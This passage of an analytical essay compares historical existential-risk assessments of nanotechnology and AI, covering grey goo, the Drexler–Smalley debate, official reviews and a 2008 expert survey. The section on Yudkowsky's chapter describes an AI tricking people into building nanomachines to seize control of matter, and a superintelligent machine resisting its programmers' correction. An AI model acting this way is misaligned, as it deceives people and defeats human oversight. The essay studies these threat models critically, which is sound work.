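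Machines slow enough to escape thermal monitoring would need many years to destroy the biosphere, and plants might grow back as quickly as the machines consumed them. Freitas estimated that the machines would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter each year to outpace the regrowth.

### Whether a warning would help

Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would detect the machines early enough for people to defend themselves. He recommended continuous infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface, a long-term research programme on defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building artificial creatures that forage for themselves.

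Some of Freitas's first readers were not convinced. Lorrey (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, quotes the programmer Hal Finney, who was grateful for the hard numbers but wrote that the 20-month scenario "just doesn't make sense". Finney thought that goo could not avoid detection for ever and that an escaped replicator would certainly not slow down to keep the planet cool. He found a faster and hotter outbreak more plausible.

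In a passage that Yudkowsky (2000) endorsed, Finney also noted that Freitas's defenders would have an immune system that could check every cell on the planet, while his attackers could not even match the efficiency of green plants. Goo might destroy the world many times over before anyone could build such a defence. Bradbury (2000) replied that existing sensors could already pick up very small hot spots, but a satellite that detects goo still can't stop it. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Joy also complained about the proposed defence in late 2000.

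One of Freitas's scenarios is less reassuring than his conclusion. He imagined airborne machines, made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, that could use sunlight and air to copy themselves. They could block out the Sun in two days, starting from one machine and ignoring the time needed to spread. Instruments could reliably detect a 1% dimming of sunlight, but by then only three and a half hours would remain. Freitas proposed a planet-wide net carried by defensive machines, which would take about a day to sweep the atmosphere once. Better dust monitors might give an earlier warning, but the net would still have to be ready beforehand. Finney (2000) doubted that anyone could build the airborne machines from only four elements, and Freitas agreed it would be very difficult.

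The hardest case to defend against was a deliberate attack, in which machines multiply quietly, then stop copying themselves and start destroying. While the machines were still multiplying, defenders would have several advantages, partly because a complicated machine is easier to break than to build. Freitas thought that once the destruction began, only the defenders' preparations would still be fully effective.

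Freitas was much less worried about accidents. Drexler had warned in 1986 that grey goo could result from "a simple laboratory accident", but Freitas thought that machines able to eat the biosphere would take a long period of purposeful work to build and were "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident", since there is no half-finished version in nature that a careless engineer could complete.

### The dispute between Drexler and Smalley

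All of these figures assume that somebody can build the machines. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules), did not believe anyone could. *Engines of Creation* had first drawn him into nanotechnology, but in 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. Drexler answered with an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the resulting exchange of four letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*.

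Smalley pictured an assembler as a set of tiny fingers that pick up atoms one at a time. To control a reaction, the fingers would have to control every atom near it, so several fingers would have to work in a space about a nanometre across. They would not all fit, because the fingers are made of atoms too. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would often bond to the finger holding it, and the finger could not let go.

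Drexler replied that his designs had never included such fingers. An assembler would hold a reactive molecule and bring it to the right place on the object it was building. The other atoms in the molecule would not need separate fingers, because they would already be bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes assemble molecules without fingers, as do ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins.

In his next letter, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he objected that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, and so can't make steel, silicon crystals or most of the other materials that modern technology depends on. He wrote that if Drexler had in mind an enzyme-like chemistry without water, it had eluded chemists for centuries. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, presented the remark about enzymes as a change of position, but Smalley had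 conceded only the point about fingers.

Drexler then explained that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping them apart until the right moment. If some combination gave the wrong product, engineers would try another. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together does produce a reaction, but usually not the one you want. He said he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reliable reactions was anything but "a very, very short list".

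This objection is much better than the one about fingers, because it applies to what Drexler proposed. Only experiments could show how long the list was, and Drexler relied mostly on calculations. But he may not have needed a long list, because a machine that could build only stiff carbon structures, using a handful of reactions, might still be able to copy itself.

Both men also used bad arguments. Smalley took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a sign that Drexler privately agreed the idea could not work. Drexler wrote that his analysis had withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny, but a theory can also survive because few people test it. The New Atlantis (2004) judged that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology. That was a fair comment on the published criticism, although nobody had built an assembler.

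Smalley also feared that frightening stories would make nanotechnology lose public support, and he ended by telling Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children". Drexler thought that false assurances of impossibility would eventually produce a public backlash. He also thought that a country that failed to develop molecular manufacturing would in effect be disarming unilaterally.

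Even if Smalley's argument is correct, it rules out only tough, dry machines that can consume anything. Bacteria already copy themselves in water, so dangerous replicators could still take the form of engineered organisms, like those behind Leslie's "green scum disaster" and Rees's bioerror.

### The official reviews

Comments by the Prince of Wales in 2003 led to banner headlines about grey goo in Britain, as a member of the official working group on nanotechnology recalled in Physics World. The group was part of a joint study by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. Many participants at one of the study's workshops thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). Some were more concerned that nanotubes and other tiny particles might harm people's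 health.

The working group behind the final report, *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies* (2004), had heard no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and it advised regulators to concentrate on more pressing problems. Its conclusion did not depend on such machines being impossible. This is good advice for regulators but less helpful for listing what might end humanity over a century or more, because a technology far beyond the foreseeable future could still arrive within that time. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) took a middle position, calling grey goo "probably wide of the mark" but arguing that radical nanotechnology could still bring great benefits.

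In the same week that the Drexler and Smalley letters appeared, the United States enacted a law calling for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was technically feasible for manufacturing. In self-assembly, molecules drift until they stick in the right places, as they do in a growing crystal. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) found self-assembly clearly feasible for materials and simple devices, since manufacturers already used it for both. The committee then chose to consider the harder question of building complex systems with molecular precision.

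Simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so errors accumulate as the number of parts grows, and the chance of producing an object without serious faults eventually falls almost to zero. Assemblers would face a similar problem. If Drexler's billion-atom replicator put one atom in a million in the wrong place, each copy would have about a thousand errors. A practical design would need either much greater accuracy or enough spare parts to tolerate the faults.

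Some evidence suggested that people could place individual atoms. Researchers had used the tip of a scanning probe to remove single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, and others had used this method to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning matter at that scale, but it said these slow, difficult experiments were very far from a working factory. It also pointed out that the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment, which weakens Smalley's claim about water.

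The committee neither endorsed nor rejected Drexler's larger proposals. It concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency that such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It compared this kind of work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, which engineers later built, and to then-current studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. The committee favoured funding researchers who could produce experiments, a recommendation that Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* emphasised.

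The uncertainty about efficiency also affects Freitas's argument, because he based his figure of 20 months on machines that waste a great deal of energy. If nobody could predict how much they would waste, nobody could say whether the world would have months or only hours to respond.

### Factories without free-living replicators

By 2004 Drexler had stronger reasons for discounting accidents. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", he and Chris Phoenix, director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that molecular manufacturing does not require a machine that can operate and copy itself on its own. The replicator Drexler described in 1986 floated freely in a bottle, whereas the newer proposal was a desktop factory. Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) had described one in detail. In that design, many small fabricators make tiny parts, which the factory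 joins into larger and larger parts until the product is big enough to use.

Such a factory could build another factory, so production could still grow exponentially. If each factory took a day to build another, for example, one could become a billion in 30 days. But each factory would stay where its owner put it and would depend on people for chemicals, power and instructions. A runaway replicator would have to find and digest its own food, generate its own power, carry a complete set of instructions and survive outdoors. These abilities would all be difficult to engineer and would not make a factory better at its job. Drexler concluded that nobody has an incentive to build anything like a runaway replicator. He accepted that the laws of physics allow one, but said that nobody could make it with the tools of the time.

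This is a good argument against accidental goo. Freitas had argued that goo would take deliberate effort, and Phoenix and Drexler gave a reason no company or ordinary laboratory would make that effort. But like the earlier safeguards, that reason would do little to stop someone who wanted to cause destruction, and a nanofactory would give that person the best possible tool for building a replicator.

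Phoenix and Drexler treated deliberate weapons as the greater danger mainly because they thought an attacker would not need replicators, since factories could make weapons in enormous numbers. They feared a devastating war and the kind of unstable arms race that Gubrud had predicted. In the invented example, a country that started a week before its rival would have 128 times as many factories for as long as both kept doubling. Bostrom had also ranked misuse above accidents, though he put more weight on destructive replicators.

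Weapons of this kind require only that the factories work, whereas grey goo also requires somebody to design a machine that can survive in the wild. Smalley's chemical objections, if correct, would rule out both dangers, but the improvements in factory design remove only the risk of accidental grey goo. Since the National Research Council could not predict how well molecular manufacturing would work, a reader in 2006 could reasonably dismiss grey goo and still worry about nanotechnology. Drexler complained that the publicity about grey goo had drawn attention away from competition between states. Phoenix returned to that subject with Mike Treder in their chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

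## The Global Catastrophic Risks volume and the Oxford survey of 2008

*Global Catastrophic Risks*, the last of the four works, came out in July 2008. Seth Baum (2009), who reviewed it for *Risk Analysis*, counted 25 authors and 22 chapters. Leslie, Bostrom and Rees had each written about every danger themselves, but in this book Phoenix and Treder wrote about nanotechnology and Yudkowsky wrote about AI. Two weeks after publication, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, held a conference on the same subject and asked participants how likely they thought each disaster was.

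### What the editors said about comparing risks

In their introduction, Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) loosely defined a global catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. A disaster that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would count, one that killed 10,000 or cost $10 billion would not, and the editors left the cases in between vague. Existential risks are an especially severe subset. A nanotechnology war that killed a tenth of humanity falls well within the book's scope, but it would have qualified for Bostrom's 2002 list only if it also ruined the survivors' future.

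The editors, Bostrom and Ćirković, wanted people to study such dangers together because attention and money are limited. Someone who studies one danger at a time may focus on whatever has caught the public imagination, or may recommend a precaution that reduces one risk while increasing another. The editors did not rank the dangers, although Bostrom had done so six years earlier. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids by counting craters, but nobody has a rigorous way to estimate the chance of a global totalitarian regime. The editors thought it would be "misplaced scientism" to leave out the dangers that are hard to measure, since these include many of the largest.

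They also warned readers not to judge how seriously they took a risk by the length of its chapter. The chapter on AI has 38 pages, the one on nanotechnology 23 and the one on nuclear terrorism 48.

The editors came closest to ranking the risks near the end of the introduction, where they discussed timing. They wrote that nuclear war, biotechnology, social collapse and perhaps nuclear terrorism were already substantial dangers or would become so within about a decade. Molecular manufacturing, AI and totalitarianism might become more prominent later, they wrote, and any of the three could be existential. They did not rank AI against nanotechnology in that passage. Elsewhere they called machine intelligence beyond the human level one of the main challenges to the future of humanity, adding in brackets that it was arguably *the* main one. Their strongest statement about nanotechnology was that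 the future risk could be extremely severe. A single bracketed remark is weak evidence that Bostrom had changed his mind since 2002.

In his foreword, Rees mentioned nanotechnology only as one of the innovations that would drive economic growth. He expected the new threats to come from biology, computing, environmental science and physics. He also repeated Good's line about the last invention, this time including the word "need". He advised readers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas on the fringe of science fiction.

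### Unintended consequences and hostile acts

After nine chapters of introduction and background, the book sorts the dangers into three parts.

| Part | Dangers, in the order of the chapters |
|---|---|
| Risks from nature | Supervolcanoes; comets and asteroids; supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, solar flares and cosmic rays |
| Risks from unintended consequences | Climate change; pandemics; artificial intelligence; physics experiments; social collapse |
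| Risks from hostile acts | Nuclear war; nuclear terrorism; biotechnology; nanotechnology; totalitarianism |

Bostrom and Ćirković wrote that the division was "for convenience only" and that they often placed risks fairly arbitrarily. An earthquake, for instance, is a natural event, but the number of deaths depends on where and how people build. They put pandemics under unintended consequences because germs spread along the routes people use for travel and trade.

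The volume could easily have classed nanotechnology under unintended consequences, since grey goo might arise by accident, and AI under hostile acts, since a government could use intelligent machines to conquer its neighbours. Still, its arrangement matches the main fear expressed in each chapter. It is also the reverse of the popular picture, in which robots turn on humanity out of malice and nanomachines escape from a laboratory.

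The right precautions against each danger depend on its expected cause. A nanotechnology weapon does what its owner wants, so making the technology more reliable would only improve the weapon. Prevention depends on who owns the weapon and whether anyone can defend against it. In the AI disaster that Yudkowsky described, even well-meaning makers could build a machine that does something they never wanted. To prevent this, they would have to understand their machine much better, since keeping the technology away from terrorists and dictators would not help.

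AI belongs under unintended consequences only as long as nobody knows how to control it. If engineers learned to make a superintelligence that reliably pursued whatever goals they gave it, accidents would become less likely, and people would have to worry more about who chose the goals.

### Cheap weapons and unstable arms races

Phoenix and Treder (2008) argue in *Nanotechnology as Global Catastrophic Risk* that most of what people call nanotechnology does not create new global dangers. Manufacturers use large machines to make tiny, fairly simple materials and components, which go into larger products. A new coating might improve a missile, but somebody still has to build the missile in an ordinary factory.

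Molecular manufacturing would remove that limit. A nanofactory could make finished products, including more nanofactories. Bostrom and Ćirković list much faster computers, cheap solar collectors and medical devices among the possible products. They also list weapons, some of them cheap versions of existing kinds and others that could not be made any other way.

The chapter covers six dangers in this order: global war, economic and social disruption, destructive global governance, radically enhanced intelligences, environmental degradation, and ecophagy, or grey goo. In an earlier list by Phoenix, summarised in The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), grey goo came after arms races, crime and terrorism, and the loss of privacy, but before economic disruption. Neither order is necessarily a ranking, but grey goo's last place in the chapter fits the argument Phoenix had made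 with Drexler in 2004 that a factory has no use for machines that can live in the wild. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, similarly notes in its later review, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, that somebody would have to design grey goo deliberately, and is very uncertain whether it is possible at all.

War comes first because the size of a country's arsenal would no longer depend on its heavy industry. The result could be the unstable arms race that Gubrud had predicted. In a paper archived by the Foresight Institute, he contrasted it with the stalemate that nuclear weapons had produced.

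Gubrud made the same prediction about weapons factories run entirely by advanced AI. The instability comes from the speed of production, so this part of the case for worrying about nanotechnology doesn't depend on molecular machines. Someone who agreed with Smalley that assemblers were impossible could still expect a similar arms race if machines took over the design and manufacture of ordinary weapons.

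Economic disruption is a less direct threat. In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Treder uses the example of China, where molecular manufacturing might greatly reduce poverty and pollution. But the country relied on more than $40 billion a year in foreign investment, and if foreigners stopped paying for Chinese goods, the resulting turmoil could lead to violence. Lost trade would be dangerous mainly because it would make wars and revolutions more likely, not because it would kill millions of people by itself. Countries that trade heavily have more to lose by fighting each other.

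Phoenix and Treder conclude that without some protective force, many individuals, groups, companies and nations could become able to kill everyone who lacked protection. Bostrom and Ćirković quote this conclusion at length and call it rather alarming. Phoenix and Treder write that the chance of at least one powerful actor being insane "is not small". Somebody could also release the weapons by accident, perhaps through an automated system that reacted too quickly, or two powers could escalate a conflict until one of them used a doomsday weapon. Unless people can prepare adequate defences, they write, the number of actors trying to get such weapons must be as small as possible.

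The danger grows with the number of owners. If each owner had, to use an invented figure, a 0.5% chance per year of releasing a doomsday weapon through madness or error, the total risk would be about 1% a year with two owners and about 9.5% with twenty. The number of pairs that might go to war grows even faster, from one with two owners to 190 with twenty.

By this reasoning the safest number of owners is one, but a single owner could rule the world. Phoenix and Treder's list includes destructive global governance, and Bryan Caplan's chapter on totalitarianism explains why it might last. Caplan argued that past totalitarian regimes were fragile partly because a dictator's successor might be a reformer, and partly because their subjects could see that people lived better abroad. Subjects of a world government would have no foreign countries to compare it with, and better surveillance or longer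 lives for its leaders might solve the succession problem. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, their abstract for the Oxford conference, Treder and Phoenix listed worldwide oppressive government among the dangers but said that some form of international regulation might still be necessary. The hardest practical problem their argument raised was how to get enough control to prevent a war without creating a tyranny.

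All of this depends on somebody building a nanofactory. In 2003 Phoenix saw "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades and thought it might take only ten years, but nobody had built a nanofactory by 2013. Phoenix and Treder described the risks as having "high probability", which was reasonable only if you shared their confidence in the technology.

### Minds unlike human minds

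Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, had drafted his chapter (Yudkowsky 2006) two years before the book came out. The published version, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, opens by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. Much of the chapter is about the mistakes people make when they think about AI.

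He began with the habit of imagining that other minds work like human ones, which he traced to evolution. If a complex organ requires ten genes and half the population has each of them, only one individual in 1,024 would have all ten, so natural selection can build such an organ only if nearly everyone already has most of the parts. Members of a species therefore share the same complicated machinery, including that of emotion. A person can predict other people fairly well by imagining themselves in their place, but has no reason to expect this to work on a machine.

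People attribute human limits to nonhuman minds even when they know better. Yudkowsky cited an experiment by Barrett and Keil, whose subjects firmly believed that God could be in several places and attend to several things at once. But when they retold stories about God, they described someone who was in one place and finished one task before starting the next. Another group read the same stories with God replaced by Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth, and made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

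Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a map of all possible minds, with humanity as a tiny dot. He thought two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia, so it makes no sense to predict that "AIs" will attack humanity or cure cancer without knowing which design somebody has built. He named one version of this error the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes only if the machine also wants to bake them. Pessimists who assume that a powerful AI would wipe people out and optimists who assume that it would save them both overlook what the AI would want.

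This argument counts against all confident predictions, including those of doom. It also doesn't show that the first powerful AI would be especially strange, since engineers don't choose designs at random. A machine that learned from human writing, for example, might start out much closer to people than a mind chosen at random would, though it could sound human without sharing human aims. Yudkowsky compared AI researchers to civil engineers, who can't predict whether an arbitrary structure will hold up a lorry but can choose a bridge design whose strength they can calculate. He wanted AI researchers to choose a mind in the same way, and called the knowledge they would need "Friendly AI".

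He divided failures into two kinds. In a philosophical failure, the makers give the machine the wrong goal. Many early communists sincerely expected their system to make workers happier. Programmers who built their favourite political system into an AI would prevent the AI from correcting them when the results turned out badly.

In a technical failure, the machine doesn't do what its makers think they told it to do. Yudkowsky's example was a proposal by Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to make that happiness their basic goal. A weak machine could produce smiling faces only by doing things people liked, but a powerful enough one might find it easier to cover the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiles. This failure is particularly dangerous because every test during development would have gone well. Hibbard replied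 that in his design people would keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness by agreeing or disagreeing with it. That would help while people could still correct the machine, but Yudkowsky expected a machine smarter than its programmers to resist and probably win.

### The atomic pile and the speed of self-improvement

If AI improved slowly, people could watch it and fix mistakes as they appeared. Yudkowsky thought it might improve too quickly for that because, as Good had argued in 1965, a machine that improves its own design also gets better at improving it. To answer readers who pointed out that AI research had always been slow, he told the story of the first nuclear reactor.

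In 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues stacked layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The important number is *k*, the average number of further splits that each split causes through its neutrons. Below 1, the reaction dies out. The physicists had built the pile up gradually, layer by layer, but on 2 December, when Fermi had a control rod pulled out far enough, *k* reached 1.0006 and the reaction began to grow by itself. An average neutron lasted about a tenth of a second, which allowed about 1,200 generations in two minutes:

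1.0006^1,200 ≈ 2

The nuclear reaction doubled every two minutes. Without the small fraction of neutrons that are released several seconds after the rest, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky concluded that the speed of research does not indicate the speed of what the researchers eventually build.

He also used the story to argue that steady progress can lead to a sudden change. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average, the chain stops after about 1,670 improvements. If each leads to 1.0006, the expected number has no limit, even though the two machines might look almost identical to the people building them.

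The analogy is weaker as evidence that this would happen. Fermi could calculate *k* in advance and correctly predicted which layer would be enough. Nobody could calculate the corresponding number for AI, and it might fall as the machine used up the easy improvements. Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect a jump. He noted that human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, but humans went from caves to skyscrapers very quickly by evolutionary standards. But much of that progress came from people accumulating and sharing knowledge over thousands of years. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not calculate this precisely, but he considered sharp jumps likely.

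His advice depended less on the forecast than on the consequences of being wrong. An AI designed to stay friendly through a sudden jump should also stay friendly if progress is slow, but a plan that relies on slow progress may fail completely if there is a jump. That is a good reason to prepare for a jump even if one thinks it improbable.

### Nanotechnology as a means for AI

Yudkowsky argued that a very intelligent program could be dangerous even without a body. Like Drexler, he thought a machine could think a million times faster than a person. Such a mind would find human hands far too slow and would look for a faster way to act on the world. Molecular nanotechnology was the obvious candidate, because its machines could perform more than a million operations a second and build copies of themselves from atoms, which are available everywhere.

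He sketched one way an AI might persuade or trick people into making its first crude molecular machines, then use those to build better ones. He guessed this could take about a week once the AI could solve the design problems. A week would give it more than 19,000 years of thinking time. After that, the AI could rearrange the solar system to suit its goals, whatever they were. It could harm people without hating them, because "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else".

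Bostrom's calculator and paperclip maker were similar, but Yudkowsky explained how a clever program could gain control over matter. In Phoenix and Treder's chapter, people start a war and fight it with weapons made using nanotechnology. In Yudkowsky's chapter, an AI forms a plan to reach its own goal and carries it out with the same technology. The two chapters therefore partly describe the same danger, and adding their probabilities together would count some disasters twice.

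The one-week timetable is the least convincing part. Even an AI that thought a million times faster would have to wait for people to run its first experiments at ordinary speed, unless it could work out the whole design by calculation. In 2006 the National Research Council had found that nobody could reliably predict what molecular manufacturing would be able to do. Yudkowsky did not insist on the details, warning that each one added to a story makes the whole less probable and that a smarter mind might find a better route. His general argument would still work if the AI had another fast way of acting on the world, or if it acted more slowly through robots and ordinary factories. If assemblers are impossible, people would probably have more time to notice what was happening.

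### Why Yudkowsky wanted AI first

Like Bostrom, Yudkowsky thought that a successful AI would help people deal with nanotechnology but that nanotechnology would not help them make AI friendly. He went further and argued that nanotechnology would make AI more dangerous.

The faster computers become, the less researchers need to know about how a mind works to build one by brute force. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence through an enormous number of trials, with no understanding at all. But making an AI friendly requires knowing how a mind works, so better hardware makes it easier to succeed at AI while failing at friendliness, which Yudkowsky considered the one unacceptable combination.

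Nanocomputers would be among the first, easiest and safest-looking products of molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky imagined a benign group of governments that developed the technology and did everything right: it prevented accidents, set up defences against hostile replicators and restricted access to the most dangerous machines. In his scenario, the computers spread anyway, and somebody used one to build an AI that nobody understood.

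This makes his argument considerably stronger than Bostrom's, as the earlier example shows. Suppose again that superintelligence carries a 30% risk of disaster and that a good superintelligence would remove any danger from nanotechnology. Now suppose that widely available nanocomputers would raise the risk from superintelligence to 50%.

| Risk from nanotechnology itself | Total risk, superintelligence first | Total risk, nanotechnology first, if nanocomputers make no difference | Total risk, nanotechnology first, with nanocomputers |
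|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 44% | 60% |
| 2% | 30% | 31.4% | 51% |
| None | 30% | 30% | 50% |

If replicators are harmless, Bostrom's reason for putting superintelligence first no longer holds, but Yudkowsky's still does because he also worried about what people would do with the computers.

The weakness of this argument is that it isn't specific to nanotechnology. Ordinary chips were getting faster every year, and if they became powerful enough, people would face the same problem without any assemblers. Yudkowsky recognised this, and called faster hardware an often overlooked danger of other technologies. But he would not have campaigned to restrict supercomputers for AI research, because he thought the benefits doubtful and expected AI researchers to fight the idea "tooth and nail". He also pointed out that while inspectors can look for enriched uranium, the raw materials for AI were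 already in wristwatches and dishwashers.

He also had little faith in Drexler's proposal to develop defences against nanotechnology first, because defence usually requires more sophistication than attack. People had guns for centuries before they had bullet-proof vests, and still have no shield against a nuclear explosion.

Changing the order in which two technologies arrive means slowing one down or speeding the other up. Yudkowsky thought that slowing a technology required a majority of countries or voters, and that giving it up required everyone, but that a small group with enough talent and money could speed one up. He thought $100 million was hard to raise but far easier to get than worldwide political change. He therefore recommended funding research on Friendly AI immediately, because the first AI to pass some threshold of ability might be able to stop all later ones, and its makers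 would have to get it right on the first attempt.

That is different from recommending faster progress in AI generally. Work that made machines more capable without making them friendlier would bring AI forward relative to nanotechnology, but it would also leave less time to solve the harder problem of making them friendly. The phrase "AI before nanotechnology" can obscure this distinction, and a laboratory that wanted to move quickly could adopt it as a slogan without doing the safety research.

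### The Oxford survey

The conference ran from 17 to 20 July 2008 at Oxford's business school. The Oxford Martin School's *Conference* (2008) describes the speakers as leading experts on different global risks, from many disciplines. Topics ranged from supernovae to nuclear terrorism, and Yudkowsky gave a talk on the first full day. The organisers also gave participants an informal survey asking for their best guess at the chance that various disasters would happen before 2100.

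Participants gave separate estimates for at least a million deaths, at least a billion deaths, and human extinction. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers.

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
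| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction from any cause | | | 19% |

Nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI tied for first place as causes of extinction, each well ahead of nuclear war. For smaller disasters, nanotechnology weapons were clearly ahead of AI. The typical respondent thought them two and a half times as likely as AI to kill a million people, and almost as likely as nuclear weapons, which already existed.

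The survey's figures for AI are the same for a billion deaths and for extinction. Bostrom and Ćirković had written that with superintelligence as Yudkowsky imagined it, people might be "either completely safe or altogether doomed", with little in between, and the respondents seem to have agreed. A war can end after any number of deaths, but a superintelligence that could use people's atoms for something else would have no reason to stop at a billion.

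Respondents gave nanotechnology accidents only a tenth of the extinction risk they gave nanotechnology weapons, which is further evidence that concern about grey goo had declined. Bostrom's 2002 list also ranked misuse above accidents, but it placed nuclear war between nanotechnology weapons and superintelligence. Survey respondents considered superintelligence five times as likely as nuclear war to end humanity. The difference may reflect a change of opinion or only that different people were answering.

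The numbers are weak evidence about the actual risks, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat them with caution. They did not report how many people answered. People who attended a conference on global catastrophes had probably thought about the subject more than most, but they were also more likely to find it worrying. The survey gave an astronomer's guess about AI the same weight as a computer scientist's, and nobody had a record of past disasters from which to estimate the chance of a nanotechnology war.

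Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, which could also have raised the medians, since, as they noted, some people might have meant zero. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the median is 5%. If two others leave the question blank because they think the disaster impossible, the median for all seven should be 2%. This could matter a great deal for nanotechnology and AI, which many people thought would never work as their advocates predicted.

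The questions also split nanotechnology into weapons and accidents but kept AI as one item. Psychologists have found that people tend to give a higher total when a question breaks a danger into parts, an effect called unpacking bias, so the split may have raised the estimates for nanotechnology. People asked for a rough guess also tend to choose round numbers, so the tied medians of 5% could hide a real difference between the two risks.

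The categories also overlap, since nuclear wars are wars and a government could use an engineered virus or nanotechnology in a war. The eight extinction figures add up to about 17.6%, close to the overall estimate of 19%, but this sum counts some disasters more than once and leaves out others that respondents suggested, such as a totalitarian world government, climate disasters and asteroid impacts. Medians of separate questions also need not add up to the overall estimate.

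Baum regretted that the book had no chapter on methods for collecting expert opinion, such as the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. The Oxford organisers published a single round of guesses without reasons, so readers can't tell whether the people who gave AI a high figure expected a sudden jump in intelligence, or whether those who feared nanotechnology weapons had the arms race in mind.

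The survey also asked what participants would recommend to governments. Several wanted nuclear disarmament, or at least arsenals too small to threaten humanity's survival, and many were interested in defences against the misuse of biotechnology. They disagreed about nanotechnology and AI. Some would have refused to fund these technologies, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure the right people got them first.

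## Why the lists grouped nanotechnology with AI

All four works include both nanotechnology and AI, but they class and connect the two in different ways.

| | *The End of the World* (1996) | "Existential Risks" (2002) | *Our Final Century* (2003) | *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class of nanotechnology | Man-made disasters that often go unrecognised | Bangs (two entries) | No separate class | Hostile acts |
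| Class of AI | The same, under "computers" | Bangs and shrieks | No separate class | Unintended consequences |
| Rank | None | Nanotechnology first and sixth among the bangs, superintelligence fourth | None | None |
| Link between the two | Nanomachines would carry tiny computers | Superintelligence would speed up nanotechnology and help people defend against it | Both may one day threaten people | AI could use nanotechnology as a tool, and nanocomputers would make dangerous AI easier to build |
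| Overall risk | 30% | At least 25% | At least 50% | No single figure |
| What the figure covers | Human extinction within five centuries | Any existential disaster, with no time limit | Collapse of civilisation by 2100 | |

None of the four works has a class for just nanotechnology and AI. Leslie's class also contains extraterrestrials and unwillingness to rear children, Bostrom's "bangs" include asteroids, and the 2008 editors put the two technologies in different parts of their book. Joy's trio of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics comes closest, but he was writing a warning, not a list. The question is therefore why these authors all took seriously two technologies that nobody had built, and why they so often mentioned them together.

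The classes can't be compared, because Leslie sorted dangers mainly by how well known they were, Bostrom by their effect on humanity's future, and the 2008 editors mainly by how they would come about. Two authors could therefore agree about everything nanotechnology might do and still put it in different classes.

The overall estimates in the last row of the table are also hard to compare. Spreading Leslie's 30% evenly over five centuries gives about 7% per century (1 − 0.7^(1/5)), but that is a chance of extinction, whereas Rees's 50% is a chance of collapse. Bostrom's figure has no time limit, so it can't be converted to a rate per century.

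### Self-replication and runaway growth

One possible reason the lists grouped nanotechnology with AI is that both could copy themselves. Joy made this argument, and *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) discusses it under the heading "The Threat of Self-Replicating Technologies".

Leslie's list doesn't fit the grouping of nanotechnology with AI well. He compared grey goo to a modified organism that chokes out other life, so for him self-replication connected nanotechnology with biology. By 1999 he had merged those two into a single item, "disasters from genetic engineering or from nanotechnology", and listed the replacement of people by computers separately.

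Self-replication explains only part of Bostrom's list. His nanotechnology entries depend on machines that copy themselves, but a single superintelligence with the wrong goal would be enough to kill everyone. Copying matters more among the risks he calls "whimpers", where he points out that uploads and machine intelligences could reproduce almost instantly and so evolve much faster than people do.

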